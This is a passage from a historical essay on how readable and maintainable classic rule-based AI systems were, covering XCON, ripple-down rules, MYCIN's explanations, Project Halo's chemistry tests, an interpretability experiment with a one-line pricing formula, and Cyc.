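In October and November 1979, six DEC experts checked R1's configurations for 50 recent orders. They spent eight hours on the first order, two on the second, and about one on each of the rest. They found 12 mistakes, ten of them in details finer than people normally worked out when configuring a machine. McDermott reported in *R1* (1980) that R1 configured all the orders correctly after the responsible rules were changed. He described making similar repairs during development by finding the offending rule, asking an expert what was wrong with its conditions, and then editing the rule or splitting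 it in two.

This is evidence that traceability and local readability were useful. McDermott could trace a bad diagram to a rule, and an expert who was not a programmer could discuss that rule with him. But the experts who approved R1 for use did so by studying its diagrams rather than by reading its 750 rules.

McDermott also measured how closely the rules were connected. R1 had 772 rules by June 1980, and he examined 666 of them, leaving out those that only produced output. On average, three different rules could run immediately after any given rule. That makes about 2,000 direct links among almost 443,000 ordered pairs of rules, or fewer than one pair in 200. The grouping of rules by subtask had evidently worked, and a programmer who changed one rule did not have to consider all the others.

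Even so, the number of possible runs was enormous. If every step has three possible successors, ten steps can follow 59,049 sequences, and R1 applied an average of 1,056 rules to each test order. As with a deep decision tree, a person could follow one run but not all of them. The figure of three also counts only immediate successors, and a rule that fills a slot can affect another rule hundreds of steps later.

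### From 750 rules to 6,200

DEC started using R1 in manufacturing in January 1980 and called it XCON. *R1 And Beyond* (Stephen Polit, 1984) describes how the company learned to maintain it. Most of the maintenance group were engineers with no expertise in AI, and none knew OPS4. They needed about a year, and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon, before they could take over. When a related program for sales staff arrived, DEC had to train more people because the XCON group had no time for a second system. The company later gave its trainees a fourteen-week course and then a nine-month apprenticeship in building expert systems.

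Some of this training covered an unfamiliar language and style of programming, so it doesn't measure how hard XCON itself was to understand. Still, DEC clearly did not expect an engineer to read the rules and start editing them. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system.

XCON kept growing. In 1984 McDermott and Judith Bachant of DEC published a retrospective called *R1 Revisited*, and Kube-Dojo's *The Rule-Based Fortune*, an online history, gives several rule counts from that period. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987), in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, provide the largest figure:

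| Date | Approximate number of rules | Source |
|---|---:|---|
| April 1979 | 250 | McDermott |
| September 1979 | 750 | McDermott |
| June 1980 | 772 | McDermott |
| End of 1980 | 850 | Kube-Dojo |
| 1982 | 2,000 | Kube-Dojo |
| November 1983 | 3,300 | Kube-Dojo |
| 1987 | 6,200 | Soloway and colleagues |

Other accounts give somewhat different rule counts for XCON. Polit gave 2,500 in an article based on a 1983 talk, and Bobrow and colleagues gave about 3,500 in 1986. The 1986 figure was probably already old when it appeared, since otherwise XCON's rule count would have nearly doubled in a year.

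Bobrow and colleagues also sorted about 2,500 of the added rules by purpose. About 35% dealt with new types of computer, and about 15% extended the task to things such as laying out cables. Nearly all the rest, a little under half of the total, refined what XCON already did, because the original task kept turning out to have more special cases than the existing rules covered. Developing R1 into XCON took over 50 person-years, whereas McDermott had built the version that passed the 1979 test in less than one.

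DEC sorted problem reports into five kinds: wrong component descriptions in the database, incorrect configuration rules, incomplete configuration rules, bad data entry, and confusion on the part of the person reporting the problem. A particular employee was responsible for each of the first four. Sometimes one of these employees had to redesign a whole set of rules because of how it interacted with earlier ones. According to Kube-Dojo, missing and incorrect rules could become rare while missing component descriptions remained a difficulty. DEC had 5,500 descriptions by late 1983, and each new product required more.

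Soloway and colleagues reported in 1987 that about half of XCON's 6,200 rules changed every year. That is about 3,100 changes a year, or twelve every working day. Someone who had learned the entire program would have found about half of that knowledge out of date a year later. Soloway and colleagues considered XCON's performance satisfactory but said the system was becoming harder and harder to change.

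Knowledge of how the rules interacted would have gone out of date even faster. A set of 6,200 rules contains 19,216,900 pairs, though most of these pairs never apply together. If the changes fell at random, only about a quarter of the pairs would still consist of two unchanged rules after a year, so a maintainer who had worked out how two rules affected each other would usually have had to check again by then.

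XCON was still useful to DEC. Bobrow and colleagues reported that it configured over 97% of the orders for VAX-11 computers, the family DEC first built it for, and they judged it well worth its high maintenance cost. Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, a course page, says that it had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 with 95–98% accuracy and was estimated to save DEC $25 million a year. Many of the yearly changes must also have been made to handle new products rather than to fix mistakes. That the program kept working through 3,100 changes a year suggests its maintainers understood the parts they were changing fairly well. An engineer can repair one part of a program without being able to predict what the whole program will do, and XCON's maintainers could check their repairs with experts and against past orders.

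### Making the order of steps explicit

DEC responded to the difficulty by developing a new rule language, RIME ("R1's implicit made explicit"), and rewriting XCON in it. In the original XCON, the order of events had depended partly on conditions about the current step and partly on OPS's preference for special cases. RIME gave programmers a fixed set of roles for rules. Some rules proposed actions, others eliminated unsuitable ones or chose between the rest, and others carried out the chosen action.

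In this style, the cabinet example would have one rule that proposes the disk drive for the slot and another that proposes the tape drive. A third rule would give priority to a disk drive with the operating system. To find out which part gets the slot, a maintainer could look among the rules for choosing, without having to count conditions or work out which fact was newest. The maintainer could also see that giving the slot to one part takes it away from the other. But RIME would not supply the missing rule for a tape drive without a slot.

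Soloway and colleagues assessed how much easier XCON-in-RIME might be to maintain. DEC was still writing it, and Bachant worked on the project, so their study is closer to an informed forecast than to a record of how easy the new version was to maintain. DEC's decision to rewrite the program is probably stronger evidence, because the existing version was profitable and made of readable rules, and DEC's staff still concluded that those rules left too much implicit.

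### GARVAN-ES1 and knowledge out of context

Staff at the Garvan Institute of Medical Research in Sydney found GARVAN-ES1, an expert system that interpreted thyroid tests, difficult to maintain. Compton and Jansen, who helped maintain it, attributed the difficulty to the way experts explain their decisions. In their view, experts give reasons why a decision is correct, never an account of how they reached it. They thought these reasons depend on who is listening and what the listener might otherwise believe.

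A doctor might say that a patient has an underactive thyroid "because the TSH is high". (TSH is the hormone that stimulates the thyroid.) This is a good reason for that patient in that conversation. But once a programmer turns it into a rule, the inference engine also applies it to patients the doctor never had in mind, including some who are already receiving treatment. Compton and Jansen thought such statements were accurate in context, and that the problems came from taking them out of it.

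This helps explain how a rule can seem right to everyone who reads it and still produce bad results. Like the doctor, the reader assumes a normal situation, but that assumption isn't in the program. Asking the doctor to think of every exception in advance doesn't work well either. *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits*, from the same line of research, warns that even a system that seems fairly complete is liable to make stupid errors. The number of possible combinations of data is huge, most of them may never occur, and experts tend to speculate when asked about cases outside their experience.

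### Corrections as exceptions

Compton and Jansen outlined a method called *ripple-down rules*, which keeps each correction together with the case that prompted it. Here is an invented example for thyroid tests:

```
IF TSH is high
THEN "underactive thyroid"                          (patient A)
    EXCEPT IF the patient takes thyroxine
    THEN "dose may be too low"                      (patient B)
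        EXCEPT IF treatment began under six weeks ago
        THEN "too early to judge the dose"          (patient C)
```

The first rule comes from patient A, who has a high TSH and is not receiving treatment. Patient B also has a high TSH, so the program gives the same comment it gave for A, but B already takes thyroxine, a replacement for the missing hormone. The pathologist rejects the comment and writes a better one. The program then shows how B differs from A, and the pathologist selects "takes thyroxine" as the reason for the new comment. The program adds the new rule as an exception to the first and stores B's case with it. Patient C's case then leads to an exception to the second rule.

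The method prevents the kind of failure in the cabinet example, where a new rule disturbed a part it didn't mention. The second rule can't affect anyone whose TSH is normal, because the program checks it only after the first rule has matched. It can't change the comment for patient A either, because the pathologist had to base it on a difference between A and B. In Minsky's account, a programmer who kept adding patches ended up hoping that the program would work. Ripple-down rules are also patches, but each one applies only to cases matched by the rule it corrects, and the program keeps a case to check it against.

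That protection covers only the cases the program has stored. The third rule applies to every patient who takes thyroxine, has a high TSH and began treatment less than six weeks ago. If the old comment was right for one of them whose case isn't stored, it will change without anyone noticing. The knowledge base can also become repetitive. A pathologist who has explained the effect of thyroxine on patients with a high TSH may have to explain it again for patients with a low TSH, because the exception exists only under the first rule.

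The method has lasted much longer than XCON's original design. Compton and Kang's *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules* describes PEIRS, a system that wrote comments on laboratory results at St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney from 1991 to 1995. A trainee pathologist built it up to about 2,000 rules, adding all but about 200 of them while it was in routine use. PEIRS commented on about 100 of the roughly 500 reports the laboratory issued each day, and a pathologist checked the comments. The hospital stopped using PEIRS because a new information system could not exchange data with it.

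Members of the group then founded Pacific Knowledge Systems, in which Compton has a small shareholding. Its customers have built more than 800 knowledge bases, and the largest has about 16,000 rules, more than twice as many as XCON had in 1987. The median time to add a rule is a minute or two. One knowledge base grew to 3,000 rules over eight years. Its pathologists spent about 28 hours adding rules in the first year and about ten hours or less in each later year. That is at most about 98 hours in total, or about two minutes per rule. These figures come from the developers themselves, but they are consistent with each other.

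Adding a rule to XCON probably took longer. The comparison is not entirely fair, because a comment on a blood test is much simpler than a plan for a computer with 90 parts, in which each placement limits the next. The short times are also weak evidence that anyone understands the knowledge base. Compton and Kang explain that adding a rule is quick because the pathologist has already noticed what is unusual about the case and only has to select it on the screen. The pathologist doesn't need to have read the existing rules, even when there are about 16,000 of them.

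Ripple-down rules therefore made large rule bases maintainable mostly by removing the need to understand them. A pathologist can still trace a comment through the exceptions that led to it and look at the case behind each one. Individual rules are slightly harder to read than in an ordinary rule base, since "except if the patient takes thyroxine" means little without the rule above it. A person could predict what the program will do with a new patient by following the exceptions one at a time, but that amounts to running the program by hand. The method's developers never promised more than this. *Simulated Expert Evaluation of Multiple Classification Ripple Down Rules* explicitly rejects the idea of extracting or "mining" an expert's knowledge.

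Users of the method also rely on checking the output, as DEC did. Pathologists reviewed PEIRS's comments, and users of the later software can choose how much human review its reports get. Over 80% of patient-specific reports now go out without human review.

One comparison suggests that the knowledge of the people who write the rules can improve a program's results in unfamiliar cases, even if nobody can keep all the rules in mind. Researchers at IBM used ripple-down rules to clean up Indian street addresses and compared them with a commercial tool and two statistical methods. All the methods did about equally well on addresses from the area that had supplied the training data, but the ripple-down rules did much better on addresses from all over India. Compton and Kang presume that this was because the people who wrote the rules knew what an address should look like, whereas the statistical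 methods had only data from one area.

Erudine, a company that has since closed, used the same approach to replace old software. Its analysts took cases the old program had processed and added rules until the new system gave the same results, without having to work out how the old program reached them. Compton and Kang speculate that this became laborious when the results were complicated, because the analyst then had to construct the whole output rather than just pick out the feature that distinguished one case from another.

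## What systems' explanations of their own reasoning revealed

A pathologist who works with ripple-down rules can look up the exceptions behind any comment. MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s that advised doctors on infections, went further by letting them question it during a case. It had the kind of display Buchanan recommended in his reply to Weizenbaum. Researchers later tried to teach medical students from MYCIN's explanations and asked chemistry professors to grade explanations from newer systems, and the results were often disappointing.

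### Asking MYCIN why and how

The car program started from facts and added conclusions, but MYCIN worked backward. It began with a question, such as which organism was causing an infection, and looked for rules whose conclusions would answer it. Each condition of those rules became a new question. When the rules couldn't supply an answer, MYCIN prompted the doctor for one.

Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, printed a consultation in which MYCIN asks whether a patient caught an infection in the hospital. This is the rule behind the question, in simpler words:

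```
Rule 37: IF the organism is gram-negative
         AND it is rod-shaped
         AND it can grow with or without oxygen
         AND the patient caught it outside the hospital
         THEN it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae (0.8)
```

"Gram-negative" describes how a bacterium reacts to a standard dye, and the Enterobacteriaceae are a family that includes *E. coli*. The 0.8 measures how strongly the conditions support the conclusion, with 1 meaning certainty.

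Instead of answering MYCIN's question, the doctor types WHY. MYCIN replies that it is trying to determine the organism's family, and it prints Rule 37 with the first three conditions marked as established and the fourth still open. The doctor types WHY again, and MYCIN explains that it needs the family for Rule 3, which can identify the organism. The doctor then types HOW and the number of the oxygen condition, and MYCIN replies that Rule 27 supported it with a strength of 0.8. Finally, the doctor uses HOW to ask about the dye test, and MYCIN replies that the doctor supplied that result in question 11.

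MYCIN could answer questions about its reasoning because it kept a record as it ran. The record was a tree of questions, and each entry listed the rules MYCIN had tried, whether they had succeeded and, if not, which condition had failed. The WHY command moved up the tree, and the HOW command moved down it. The rules were in Lisp, but they were all built from a library of 60 basic operations. Each operation had an English template, so the program could translate any rule into English, including newly added ones.

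This exchange is locally readable and traceable, because a doctor can read Rule 37 and see exactly where it fits in the run. It doesn't make the program predictable, since the tree doesn't exist until the program has worked on the case. Doctors could also ask general questions, such as how MYCIN decides that an organism might be *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. For that question, MYCIN listed five rules and the kinds of evidence they generally used, but doctors still had to work through the rules by hand to find out what they would do with a new patient. The exchange about Rule 37 doesn't make the program verifiable either, because the record of one case can't prove anything about all the others.

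### What the rules left out

William Clancey, a computer scientist who joined the MYCIN project in 1975, soon had trouble with one of its simplest rules, which told the program not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recalled that he knew what every word meant but could not see why the rule was correct. MYCIN contained no record of the reason, which is that the drug collects in growing bones and can permanently blacken a child's teeth.

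Clancey later built GUIDON, a program to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules. He had expected MYCIN's explanations to do much of the teaching. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article, he reported that they helped students surprisingly little. The explanations were accurate but covered only rules and goals. MYCIN could report that it had rejected tetracycline because the patient was six, but it could not tell a student why a six-year-old shouldn't take the drug.

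The missing reason matters for treatment as well as teaching. A doctor who knows that the rule is meant to prevent stained teeth may decide to break it when the infection could kill the child. Wallis and Shortliffe described another MYCIN rule, for combining the antibiotic carbenicillin with a drug from a second group. The rule didn't include the reason, which is that the two drugs reinforce each other against serious *Pseudomonas* infections.

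When Clancey asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, they often couldn't, or answered so slowly and tentatively that they evidently weren't describing steps they normally went through. MYCIN had the opposite limitation to the one Compton and Jansen saw in experts. It could show how it had reached a conclusion but had no information about why any step was correct.

Clancey also found that the order of a rule's conditions mattered. Here is a rule about meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain, again in simpler words:

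```
IF the infection is meningitis
AND there is only circumstantial evidence
AND the meningitis is bacterial
AND the patient is over 17
AND the patient is an alcoholic
THEN the cause may be Diplococcus (0.3) or E. coli (0.2)
```

MYCIN checked these conditions in order, as Lisp does with the parts of an AND, and might have to ask the doctor about each one. If someone swapped the last two, the rule would reach the same conclusions, but the program might ask whether a five-year-old was an alcoholic. The age condition is there to prevent that silly question, not to serve as medical evidence.

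The first three conditions had a different purpose. MYCIN's developers put them at the top of their rules so that the program would establish that there was an infection, then that it was meningitis, then that it was bacterial, before it considered particular bacteria. Moving from the general to the specific is a sensible diagnostic strategy, and it was what a student most needed to learn. No rule stated this strategy, so MYCIN could print the conditions in order but couldn't explain their order.

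Some of MYCIN's questions also came in an arbitrary order. When several rules could answer the same question, MYCIN tried them by number, and they were numbered roughly in the order people had typed them in. In one consultation it asked about neurosurgery, crowded housing, alcoholism, throat and ear infections, removal of the spleen and burns, in roughly that sequence. A student looking for a plan in these questions could not have told from the trace that the order was accidental, because the trace showed deliberate and accidental order in exactly the same way.

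Clancey wrote a program that removed the conditions that only set the context or prevented silly questions. In the vast majority of rules, a single condition remained. The alcoholism rule originally had five conditions that all looked alike to a reader, and the program reduced them to alcoholism. It could then explain that alcoholics are more likely to inhale secretions from the mouth and throat, which carry bacteria into the lungs.

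One of the most daunting rules was a table that turned the amount of protein in a patient's spinal fluid into numbers for and against four kinds of meningitis, with a different set of numbers for each of five protein ranges. An expert summarized it for Clancey by saying that a level below 40 suggests a virus and a level above 100 suggests bacteria, fungi or tuberculosis. The expert added that infected membranes stimulate the body to produce protein. A new doctor on the project could have read every entry in the table, but would have needed something like these two remarks before daring to change one.

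Even Clancey, who had worked on MYCIN for years, needed many hours with the original authors to untangle their rules. Some terms had also changed meaning. "Significance", for example, had come to cover both evidence of infection and the absence of contamination in a sample. This did not harm MYCIN's results, but it made the rules that used the word vague.

### Recording the reasons

To fix this, Clancey reorganized MYCIN's knowledge in a new program called NEOMYCIN. It stored medical facts separately from the strategy for using them, and it expressed the strategy in general rules that didn't mention any disease. One rule was to pursue unusual causes if there were any. When NEOMYCIN was considering bacterial meningitis, it looked up which organisms were labeled "unusual causes", found listeria and two groups of bacteria, and investigated each in turn. If a student wondered why the program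 had turned to listeria, a separate rule now gave the reason.

Some of NEOMYCIN's strategy remained implicit. For instance, it considered related diseases before subtypes of the current one only because of the order in which Clancey had placed its general rules. It also couldn't explain that tetracycline is withheld from young children because it can stain their teeth, since none of the systems Clancey compared stored the medical or scientific reasons behind its rules.

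William Swartout of MIT studied the reasons behind a program's code, starting with the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, which helped doctors adjust doses of the heart drug digitalis. In *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, he pointed out that programmers need the reasons for a piece of code only while they are writing it, so the reasons never get into the code. Translating the program or a record of a run into English can't recover them. Programmers can write explanations separately and store them as text, but then they have to remember to update the text whenever they change the code.

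Swartout (1983) described XPLAIN, a system that could give reasons for a consulting program's advice because it had written the program itself. People gave XPLAIN medical facts and general principles of treatment. It derived the code from them step by step and kept a record of the derivation. Suppose one principle was to lower the dose when something makes a drug more dangerous, and one fact was that high blood calcium makes digitalis more dangerous. XPLAIN could combine them into code that checked the patient's calcium and lowered the dose if it was high. If a doctor asked why, it could cite both the principle and the fact.

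XPLAIN's justifications could go no deeper than the facts people had given it, and people still had to devise the principles and write them down. The consulting program could justify itself because people had not written its code directly, which counts slightly against the hope that writing a program by hand will make it transparent.

Ten years after his article, Clancey still thought it was right to separate strategy from medical facts, but he was less sure that each rule had one objective justification that could be stored. He preferred to record what had been wrong with the previous version and how people had been using it. He also saw a drawback in making everything explicit. Doctors follow loose advice such as "ask the general question first". If a programmer limits this advice to exact circumstances, such as when the doctor is in a hurry and the finding is rare, the program has to find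 out whether the doctor is in a hurry, and it may not follow the advice in other cases where it would help. He no longer believed that a system could be a "glass box" by itself, because that depends on the people who use it. Rosenberg had argued much the same about incomprehensibility in 1980.

### Project Halo's chemistry exam

Vulcan, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's company, organized a much more formal test of explanations in Project Halo and published the results in 2004. It hoped eventually to build a "Digital Aristotle" that could answer questions across the sciences. According to *Project Halo Update* (Gunning, Chaudhri and colleagues, 2010), the first step was to assess existing methods by having AI experts encode 70 pages of a chemistry syllabus for the Advanced Placement exam, which American high-school students take for college credit.

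Three teams took part: SRI International, working with Boeing and the University of Texas; the German company Ontoprise, which started from scratch; and Cycorp, which used part of its huge knowledge base, Cyc. They had four months to write the chemistry knowledge in formal languages. Vulcan then locked the systems on identical computers and released 100 new questions. Fifty were multiple choice, 25 required detailed answers, and 25 were "free-form" questions that went slightly beyond the syllabus. The teams translated the questions into their formal languages, and a committee checked that they hadn't added any help. Three chemistry professors graded 168 separate parts, giving each up to one point for the answer and up to one for the written justification.

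The answers were better than Vulcan had expected. Most graders gave the systems over 40%, though none gave any system more than 60%. SRI finished slightly ahead of Ontoprise, with Cycorp slightly behind them. SRI and Ontoprise got about 70% on the multiple-choice questions and Cycorp just over 50%, but Cycorp did slightly better than the others on the detailed questions. Extrapolated to the full exam, SRI's score was equivalent to a 3 out of 5, a little above the human average of 2.82.

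The justifications scored considerably lower than the answers. No system got more than 45% for them from any grader, and on the free-form questions none got more than 30%. Part of the gap arose because a system with no answer had nothing to justify, and a wrong answer rarely came with a convincing argument. The graders disagreed more about justifications than about answers, but they agreed that SRI's were the best and found Cycorp's the hardest to follow.

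The graders' main complaint was length. Some of Cycorp's justifications ran to more than 16 pages, and one grader remarked that no question on the exam needed more than half a page. The systems repeated arguments, took a long time to get to the point, and sometimes refuted every wrong option instead of proving the right one. One system's explanations often seemed to work backward from the answer. However, the graders rarely found errors in Cycorp's explanations, and a typical comment was that the calculations were correct but buried.

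To explain its answers, Cycorp's software automatically translated its proofs into English, including the arithmetic, and then filtered out some of the detail. For SRI's system, people wrote a short text for each important rule and chose which supporting facts it should display. Ontoprise's system ran a second round of inference over the record of the first and also used text that people had written. The most complete account of the reasoning was therefore the worst received, and the best received relied heavily on human editing. The questions were from high-school chemistry, and a trace of a much more capable system's reasoning would presumably be much longer.

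Another weakness of traces is that they can show every step of a calculation correctly but give no sign that the method doesn't apply. A question that all three systems failed badly illustrates this. They had to find the pH of a very dilute solution of phenol, a weak acid, and judge whether the result was acceptable. The usual shortcut is to multiply the acid's constant, 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰, by its concentration, 10⁻⁵, and take the square root. This gives a hydrogen ion concentration of about 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ and a pH of 7.4. A pH above 7 means that a solution is alkaline, which is absurd for an acid. The shortcut gives this result because it leaves out the hydrogen ions that come from the water.

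### Catching mistakes in a visible model

Perhaps the chemistry professors simply had too much to read. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested people on a model that fits on one line:

```
price = $350,000 x bathrooms + $1,000 x square feet - $260,000
```

The formula estimates the price of apartments on New York's Upper West Side. The researchers fitted its numbers to sales data rather than writing them by hand, but it is about as readable as a model can be. They recruited 1,250 Americans online for the first experiment. One group saw this formula, and another saw a version with eight factors. Two more groups got the same predictions without seeing either formula, and a fifth had no model. In the main part of the experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict for an apartment, saw its prediction,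 and then gave their own estimate of the price.

People who saw the short formula were much better at guessing its predictions than the other groups. The published statistics imply a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations in people's average error, which is large for an experiment of this kind. People who saw the eight-factor formula did worse than every other group, including those who saw no formula, so eight numbers were apparently already too many to be useful.

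The researchers also included an apartment that the model badly overpriced. The formula adds $350,000 for every bathroom and leaves out the number of bedrooms, so it prices a one-bedroom apartment of 726 square feet at $816,000 with one bathroom and $1,516,000 with three. An extra $700,000 is far too much for two more bathrooms in an apartment for one or two people. People who could see the formula corrected for this less than people who couldn't, staying closer to the inflated price by about 0.2 standard deviations. In a second experiment, with 750 people and prices a tenth as high, the difference was about 0.3. For a one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms, which the model overpriced by less, there was no clear difference in how far people departed from the model's price in either experiment.

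In the third experiment, 999 people estimated all the prices before they saw any model, and the disadvantage disappeared. The researchers suspected that the numbers in the formula had distracted people from the apartment itself. They tested this on another 800 people, some of whom saw a warning that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people who could see the formula again did worse, by about 0.35 standard deviations. With the warning, seeing the formula made no significant difference.

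These participants were members of the public guessing at prices, so the results may not carry over to a doctor or an engineer who has worked with a system for years. Seeing the formula didn't help the participants work through a list of apartments, but it did help the researchers find a way to make the model fail. The researchers noticed how much the formula added to the price for a bathroom and invented an apartment that would exploit this. They wrote that designing this trap would have been harder with a hidden model.

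### What a recorded trace guarantees

Despite these disappointments, any rule that appeared in one of MYCIN's traces had contributed to the result, unless there was a bug in recording the rule or translating it into English. The program recorded each rule as it used it, and it printed explanations from the same stored rules that the inference engine ran. A physician who explains a diagnosis the next day, by contrast, has to reconstruct the reasoning and may sincerely give reasons that played no part in it.

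The guarantee was weaker when a doctor asked why MYCIN had *not* done something. Scott and colleagues explained that the program couldn't read the code of its own inference engine. Programmers had built their knowledge of how the engine worked into the part that answered questions, so the answers could have been wrong if someone had changed the engine without updating that part. SRI's chemistry explanations carried a similar risk, since someone could revise a rule without updating its attached text.

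Still, even these answers could be very useful for finding a mistake. In one example, a doctor asks why MYCIN has ruled out streptococcus. The answer is that only Rule 33 could have identified the organism as streptococcus, and that rule requires a round organism. The doctor asks why the organism wasn't considered round and learns that it is recorded, with certainty, as a rod. If the laboratory's report describes a round organism, the doctor has found the error with two questions and needed to understand only one of MYCIN's rules.

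## Cyc and other very large hand-written knowledge bases

MYCIN dealt with a few kinds of infection, and a doctor could find that mistake by reading one rule. Cyc was supposed to contain everything people take for granted. Douglas Lenat started the project in 1984 at a research consortium in Austin, Texas, and his company Cycorp took it over in 1995. His earlier programs AM and Eurisko had stopped producing new ideas, and expert systems made absurd mistakes outside their specialties. A medical program given a description of the reddish spots on a rusty car, for instance, might diagnose measles. Lenat thought both problems came from a lack of common sense, so he hired people to write common sense down.

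### How Cyc works

Shortly before Lenat's death, he and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023) that Cycorp's staff looked for knowledge that writers leave out because readers already have it. In a sentence about someone leading a horse into a barn "while its head was still wet", readers know that the head is the horse's because barns don't have heads. If the sentence mentioned a wet roof instead, they would know it was the barn's. A staff member would write down that horses have heads and barns have roofs, then generalize each statement as far as possible while keeping it usually true. For example, "horses have heads" might become "animals have heads".

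The staff write these assertions in CycL, a formal language based on logic. CycL can express "every" and "some", what people believe or hope, and statements about other statements. Lenat and Marcus give an example of how a program can reason with such assertions. Here it is in English, with invented names:

```
Situation: Ana sees her daughter Eva take her first step.
Question:  Is Ana smiling?

Rule 1: A person's daughter is one of that person's children.
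Rule 2: People love their children.
Rule 3: Someone who sees an event knows who did what.
Rule 4: Taking one's first step is a significant accomplishment.
Rule 5: People are happy to learn that someone they love
        has accomplished something significant.
Rule 6: People smile when something makes them happy.
```

The program assumes that Ana is not smiling and looks for a contradiction. Rules 1 and 2 imply that people love their daughters, so Ana loves Eva. By Rule 3, Ana knows that Eva has taken her first step, and by Rule 4 that is a significant accomplishment. Rule 5 then implies that Ana is happy, and Rule 6 implies that she is smiling. This contradicts the assumption, so the answer is yes. The steps serve as the explanation.

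The logical notation takes some practice to read. In Lenat and Marcus's version, "parent(x, y)" means that x is the parent of y, but "daughter(p, d)" means that d is the daughter of p. A reader who assumed the same order in both would think that p was the daughter.

Each of the six rules is only usually true. Ana might be crying with joy, for example. If every rule held 95% of the time and the exceptions were independent, all six would hold about 74% of the time. Lenat and Marcus write that Cyc often produces arguments a hundred steps long. If each step were 99% reliable, all hundred would hold only about 37% of the time. A reader could check every step, find each one reasonable, and still be wrong to believe the conclusion.

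Cyc collects arguments for and against an answer and uses further rules to choose between them. Lenat and Marcus imagine a Spaniard called Fred who lives in Vitoria. If most Spaniards speak Spanish at home but most people in Vitoria speak Basque, there is an argument for each language. Cyc selects the argument for Basque because it is more specific.

Cyc also divides its assertions among contexts, or microtheories, which keep conflicting statements apart. A query about Jedi returns several names in the *Star Wars* context and the answer that there are none in the real-world context. A context can inherit from others, as the one for Canadian professional hockey does from contexts for Canadian sports, professional sports, hockey, the period after 1900 and the real world. Assertions can be short because their context supplies the place and the period. In 2023 Cyc had about 10,000 named contexts,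 and it could create others by combining them.

Contexts can record some of the circumstances that Compton and Jansen found missing from doctors' rules. But to understand an assertion, a reader then needs to know what its context assumes, what that context inherits, and how Cyc decides where a conclusion holds when its premises come from two contexts.

The inference engine is even further from what a reader of CycL might expect. In principle, one general program could derive everything that follows from the assertions, as in the example of Ana and Eva, but this is far too slow, so Cycorp wrote specialized reasoning modules. There were 20 in 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023. One solves quadratic equations and another balances chemical equations. A third handles relations that form chains, such as physical location. To answer whether Austin is in the Milky Way, it looks up the answer in a table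 it computed in advance instead of working through city, state, country and planet.

Cyc repeatedly picks the most efficient module that can make progress on a problem, until it has an answer or runs out of time. A general theorem prover was supposed to be the last resort. Lenat wrote in a footnote that more than a million queries in a row had timed out after reaching it, so Cycorp had "quietly turned the general theorem prover off" about ten years earlier. The only effect he reported was that Cyc sometimes ran a bit faster.

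The language that people read in Cyc differs from the formats that many of its modules use. Knowing what follows from the assertions isn't enough to predict an answer, because Cyc will miss a valid conclusion if no module can reach it in time. In 2007 Matthew Taylor and colleagues used machine learning to train a module that chose the order of inference steps in a research version of Cyc, and it outperformed a carefully hand-tuned one. The conclusions still rested on readable assertions, but the strategy for finding them was learned rather than written by a person.

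### Thirty-four years of reading

Lenat (1995) reported in *CYC* that people had hand-written about a million assertions, using about 100,000 concepts, in a hundred person-years. Cyc had about 2.2 million assertions in 2004 and about 24.5 million in 2017. In 2023, Lenat and Marcus put the total effort at 2,000 person-years.

At ten seconds each, reading 24.5 million assertions would take one person about 68,000 hours, or 34 working years of 2,000 hours, not counting time to consider how the assertions interact. Between 2004 and 2017, Cyc also grew faster than one person could read it, by an average of about 1.7 million assertions a year, which would take more than two working years to read at the same pace.

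Ten seconds is probably too short to check a CycL formula. GPT-3, an early large language model, translated into CycL a question about whether "you" had touched a blue object in Paris on a particular date. Lenat and Marcus write that the result "at first glance amazed the Cyc team". On closer inspection, the translation had the date touching the object, nothing in it stood for "you", and some terms had the wrong name or the wrong number of inputs. The team found these mistakes, so the formula was locally readable, but even experts needed more than a glance.

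Reading the assertions would also reveal only a small part of what Cyc could conclude from them. Lenat and Marcus estimate that a single step of reasoning could produce tens of billions of new statements. Reading ten billion of them at the same speed would take nearly 14,000 working years.

A good general rule can greatly reduce the number of assertions people have to read. Cycorp wanted Cyc to infer that no moose is a mouse, and the same for every other pair of unrelated living things. Covering the 10,000 most common kinds pair by pair would take about 50 million assertions. Instead, the staff linked Cyc to the standard biological classification and added one rule telling it to assume that two groups have no members in common unless one is a subdivision of the other. Anyone can understand this rule, but its results depend on the whole classification, so one misplaced group could cause thousands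 of wrong conclusions.

It is also unclear how much of Cyc people wrote one assertion at a time. Lenat and Marcus say people wrote tens of millions of assertions by hand, almost all of them general rules of thumb. Two thousand person-years is about four million hours, or ten minutes for each of 24.5 million assertions. But Lenat's team once estimated that a rule took about 80 minutes, including testing and debugging. At that rate, 2,000 person-years would have produced only about three million rules. Many of the assertions may be simpler than Lenat and Marcus's description suggests, or better tools may have made the work much faster. Lenat and Marcus mention language software and games that sped it up, though they say people checked every assertion.

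### The case for Cyc's transparency

Cycorp's *Cyc is a revolutionary AI platform* (2021) presents Cyc as an alternative to machine learning, which it says "can't explain its results". Lenat and Marcus make the same case in more detail. Cyc records every step of its argument and the source of every fact and rule it used. Templates translate CycL into English that they describe as somewhat stilted but readable. They think a user should be able to keep asking "why?" until the answers reach basic principles or facts that someone simply entered. MYCIN couldn't do this when a student asked why young children shouldn't take tetracycline, but Cyc could if someone had entered the facts about teeth.

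Their best example comes from a medical project by Cycorp and the Cleveland Clinic. Researchers had databases of patients' genes and diseases, but the statistical links between mutations and diseases were very unreliable. For each link, Cyc searched for a chain of causes that could explain it. In one case the mutation was next to a gene whose protein could affect a chemical reaction, and about ten steps later the chain reached disturbed bone breakdown, which would explain why the patient developed osteoporosis early. The chain also implied that the patient should have slightly raised levels of active vitamin D, which researchers could check in the database.

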